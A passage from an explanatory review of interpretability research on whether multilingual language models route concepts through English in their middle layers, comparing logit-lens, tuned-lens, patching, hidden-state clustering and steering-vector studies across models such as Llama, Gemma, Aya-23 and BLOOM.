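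Slightly more data supports the suggestion about safety. The logit lens sometimes showed vulgar words in the middle layers while a model was writing something harmless, such as a Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends. In Llama, Schut and colleagues found that the frequency of such words was 18.35% for Dutch, 11.25% for French, 8.13% for German and 6.25% for English. Llama's developers had safety-trained it in English, French and German but not in Dutch, so Schut and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over between languages. Mandarin doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also not among Llama's eight safety-trained languages, yet its figure was 7.19%, lower than those for French and German. Schut and colleagues also caution that vulgar words in the middle layers do not necessarily lead to vulgar output.

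## Where the two accounts part and what later tests show

Despite their different conclusions, both papers found English words in the middle layers before words in the output language replaced them, and both place those layers closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues cite the earlier paper, by Wendler and colleagues, as evidence for a language-neutral space, but that paper had already described the concepts in the space as biased towards English. The two groups disagree about whether all languages share one set of concepts. Wendler and colleagues think that they do, and that English words appear because they lie nearest to the shared concepts. Schut and colleagues disagree because vectors built from English sentences steered the models better than vectors built from the output language.

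### Different tasks and different uses

Schut and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the accounts. One is that a model may choose words differently when many continuations are possible than when there is one right answer.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied the logit lens to ordinary text. Using 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages, they compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation in Llama-3 8B. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. English was well ahead after layer 17 and stayed ahead until layer 31. Wendler and colleagues found the same order with their word lists, and Wu and colleagues also conclude that languages share one space. Using ordinary text instead of word lists therefore doesn't by itself lead to a different conclusion.

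The task may still affect how much English the lens shows. Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens gave English substantially more weight when they used it to generate short continuations of open-ended prompts than when they compared known translations of a single word. But they also had to change the scoring method, so either change could explain the difference.

The other proposed reconciliation is that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes. Schut and colleagues say that the earlier work focused more on how models encode concepts, and theirs on how models generate text. This fairly describes the original Llama-2 study, which only read hidden states. Later experiments changed those states. Dumas and colleagues altered translations by patching, and Wu and colleagues used English words to alter computer code. In Python, "range" can take an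 end point alone or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" to a middle layer made Llama-2 write both a start and an end in up to 67% of 159 cases where the original code had only an end point. Models evidently use these representations, but neither experiment shows whether the representations are language-neutral or English.

### What the logit lens picks up

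The lens compares a hidden state only with token vectors. Bayazit and colleagues asked whether other methods would find the same language in the same hidden states. They studied up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each and up to 27 languages.

Their main alternative uses the positions of hidden states, without converting them into words. At each layer, they collected hidden states from sentences in each language and described each collection as a cloud with a centre and a spread (a Gaussian mixture model). They could then calculate which language's cloud a new hidden state most probably belonged to. They compared this method with the lens on 882 question-answering prompts in ten languages other than English.

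The lens gave more weight to English than the hidden-state method did, especially between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still showed strong English while the hidden states already lay closest to the cloud for the language of the question. In Apertus, the most multilingual model family tested, both methods found little English.

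Both results can be correct. While a model reads a Turkish question, its hidden state has to record both what the text means and that it is in Turkish. The clouds come from text in each language, so they would reflect which language the text is in. The lens responds only to the part of the hidden state that bears on the next token, which is small according to the token-energy measurements in Llama-2. The same state could therefore lie in the Turkish cloud and contain a concept whose nearest word is English. On this interpretation, the cloud results show that the middle layers aren't English throughout, but models could still choose content words in an English-like form.

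Bayazit and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which adds a trained conversion step at each layer to predict the model's final hidden state, and found much less English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided this method because the conversion step would learn to turn any English word in a middle layer into the French or Chinese output, hiding the detour. Bayazit and colleagues share this concern and acknowledge that they have no independent way to establish which method best reflects what the model does.

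### Whole words and fragments

Tokenization can make a neutral representation look English. In Llama-3.1-70B, 55 of the 75 English forms on Schut and colleagues' word list are single tokens, compared with 19 of the 64 Dutch forms, which average 2.09 tokens. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model splits the Dutch word "stoel" (chair) into "st" and "oel". If a middle layer represents the idea of a chair equally well for both languages, the lens can show "chair" in full but only "st" for the Dutch word. Because "st" begins many other words, a reader would recognize only the English word.

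Tokenization probably exaggerates the English lead in languages such as Dutch and German, but it can't explain the whole effect, because English also leads in tests where tokenization doesn't put Chinese at a disadvantage. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, and English still came first in the translation and fill-in tasks. In the Wikipedia test, Wu and colleagues always compared one Chinese token with the first token of its translation.

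### Comparing the lens with patching, layer by layer

Qian and Scherrer provided a more direct check on the lens by running it on the same translation prompts as their patching experiments. For the 34-layer Gemma-3 4B, the two methods gave similar timings:

| Stage | Patching | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| English | Output switches to English from about layer 16 | Probability of English function words rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 |
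| Russian and other specific targets | Switches mostly begin at layers 22–24 | Probability of Cyrillic text stays at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then reaches 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33 |

The English figures in the lens column come from translations into Norwegian Nynorsk, and the Cyrillic figures come from translations into Russian. The agreement suggests that the lens can show when a language begins to matter, at least at the last token of the prompt, which is the only position Qian and Scherrer patched.

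The patching results also suggest another reason for the English words, because the signal that switched the output to English did not depend on the content of the sentence. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct English translation, patching in a state from the same sentence improved the output by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. A state from an unrelated sentence improved it by 7.8 and 28.5 points. Adding a single average direction worked about as well. After the content arrives, but before the specific target language takes effect, a hidden state might combine a neutral concept with a general tendency to write English:

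state = concept of a book + tendency towards English

The lens would show "book", and later layers would replace the tendency towards English with one towards French. The English word would then come from the model's default output language, and the concept itself could be language-neutral.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The patched states came from runs where the model had to write English, so they don't show that it has the same tendency when it has to write Russian. The lens does show English words before the Nynorsk output, but the source sentence was in English, and some of those words may be left over from it. Qian and Scherrer also describe the early signal as a default towards English and other widely used Latin-script languages, so it may not be specific to English.

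The Nynorsk result fits poorly with the idea that function words do not pass through English, since the words the lens showed were function words. But it fits the high English-routing score of an earlier Gemma model.

### Does better steering from English refute a shared space?

Schut and colleagues reject a shared space because English vectors steered better. This assumes that the sentences in each language give an equally good estimate of the direction for a topic. The English estimates may be better, because models are trained on far more English than Dutch and their hidden states for English sentences could vary less for reasons unrelated to the topic.

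Suppose that all languages share one direction, u, for "animal", and that every steering vector has length 1. The English vector has a cosine of 0.95 with u and the French vector has a cosine of 0.84. The rest of each vector is error, and the two errors are independent. (These numbers are invented.) The cosine between the two vectors is then

0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80

which is about what Schut and colleagues measured between topic vectors from different languages. At a steering strength of 5, the English vector moves the hidden state 4.75 units along u and 1.6 units in irrelevant directions. The French vector moves it 4.2 units along u and 2.7 in irrelevant directions. English steers better, even when the output is French, although the direction belongs to neither language.

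Part of the difference between real topic vectors is a consistent effect of language rather than random error, since adding a language vector brought them closer together. But a shared concept with a separate language component would also produce such an effect, so the English advantage is compatible with both accounts.

The advantage also didn't appear in every experiment. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-2 and Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment as they continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They built each language's vector from one pair of words: "good" and "bad", "bueno" and "malo", and the Chinese equivalents. English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the language of the text. Schut and colleagues cite this result as consistent with theirs, but by their own criterion, a shared space would produce equal performance.

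Schut and colleagues counted a success only if the output contained a particular word, while Wu and colleagues scored the sentiment of the whole continuation. English might have an advantage in producing a specific word but not in conveying a sentiment. Words as common as "bueno" may also give as clean an estimate as "good" does, and then the explanation based on estimation error would also predict equal performance.

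If that explanation is right, a mixture of languages could also steer better than English alone, because averaging vectors partly cancels their independent errors. With the invented numbers above, the English vector has a cosine of 0.95 with u. Averaging it with four others that each have a cosine of 0.84 with u would raise the cosine to about 0.97.

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, made a similar comparison. They built one vector from English lists of positive and negative words and another from lists in 11 languages, including English. They then steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as these continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer". An attempt succeeded if the continuation had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. Some of the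 results for Gemma-3 4B were:

| Output language | English vector | 11-language vector |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Icelandic | 62.3% | 66.8% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| German | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Japanese | 80.2% | 76.8% |

Across the three models, the 11-language vector did better than the English vector in 14 of 21 tests with less widely represented languages, often by less than a percentage point. The English vector did better in eight of nine tests with German, Chinese and Japanese. So the prediction held for many of the less widely represented languages, but not for the best represented ones.

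Other differences between the vectors could explain part of this. The 11-language vector includes words from the language it steers, which may help regardless of averaging. Laurent and colleagues also suggest that the English vectors were longer and could push a hidden state so far that the output became incoherent, a problem of strength rather than direction. They did not test vectors from the output language alone, so they did not repeat the earlier comparison that favoured English. Their results do show that English is not always the best source of a steering vector, even in models that lean towards English.

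### English or the dominant training language

If the English words come from the training data, a model trained mainly on Chinese should show Chinese words instead. Wu and colleagues tested this with Baichuan-2, whose dominant training language is Chinese. They measured how often each token occurs in each language, then used those frequencies to convert the lens's token probabilities into language probabilities. When Baichuan-2 read English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and only its final layers were closer to English. This is the reverse of what Llama-2 and Llama-3 do with Chinese text. Schut and colleagues also cite Zhong and others, who found that two models with substantial Japanese training were centred on Japanese.

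Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, examined Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 that its developers had trained further on large amounts of Chinese. When it translated English words into Chinese, the lens showed mostly Chinese across most layers, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B the lens showed mostly English until the end. The further training probably caused much of this difference, but the developers also added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which would make it easier for whole Chinese words to appear in the lens.

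The same study found a more mixed pattern in Aya-23-8B, whose training data is more balanced across languages. During translation from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest. More balanced training thus seems to weaken English's lead without necessarily removing it.

Bayazit and colleagues' cloud method gives similar results without relying on words. When a hidden state was not closest to the cloud for the question's language, the closest cloud in Llama-2 was sometimes English and sometimes another language. In Aya-23, it was often English for a limited stretch of layers. In Apertus, it was almost always a language other than English. This trend matches the one from the logit lens, although the three models differ in more than their training languages.

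BLOOM, which was trained on a relatively balanced mix of languages, is the most informative case for the dispute over shared concepts. The lens showed no clear leading language in its middle layers, and in most of the cases that Wu and colleagues inspected by hand, the nearest token was a symbol with no clear meaning. Yet using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they found that hidden states were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can therefore represent meanings similarly across languages even when the lens shows neither English nor any other language in those layers. This supports the view that the English words in Llama reflect a lean toward English within a shared space, although BLOOM is an older and weaker model and may not be typical.

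Model size may matter as well as training. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and used the lens to compare each answer in the language of the question with its English translation. In the middle layers, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models favoured the English version, but the 27-billion-parameter model favoured the language of the question. This is hard to reconcile with the English-routing scores, where Gemma-2-27B had the highest average of the four models. The measures differ, however, because English routing requires only that an English equivalent appear somewhere in the layers, even if the word in the output language is more probable. The effect of size also does not hold everywhere, since Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern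 in 70-billion-parameter models as in smaller ones.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether a lean towards English harms performance in other languages, as Schut and colleagues suggest it may. They steered the models' hidden states towards or away from English while the models answered questions in other languages. Steering towards English improved the smaller models' results, and steering away from it made performance significantly worse. For these questions, the English-like representation seems to have given the models access to knowledge they couldn't retrieve as well through the other language. They did not test for unnatural wording or cultural bias, where a lean towards English could still do harm.
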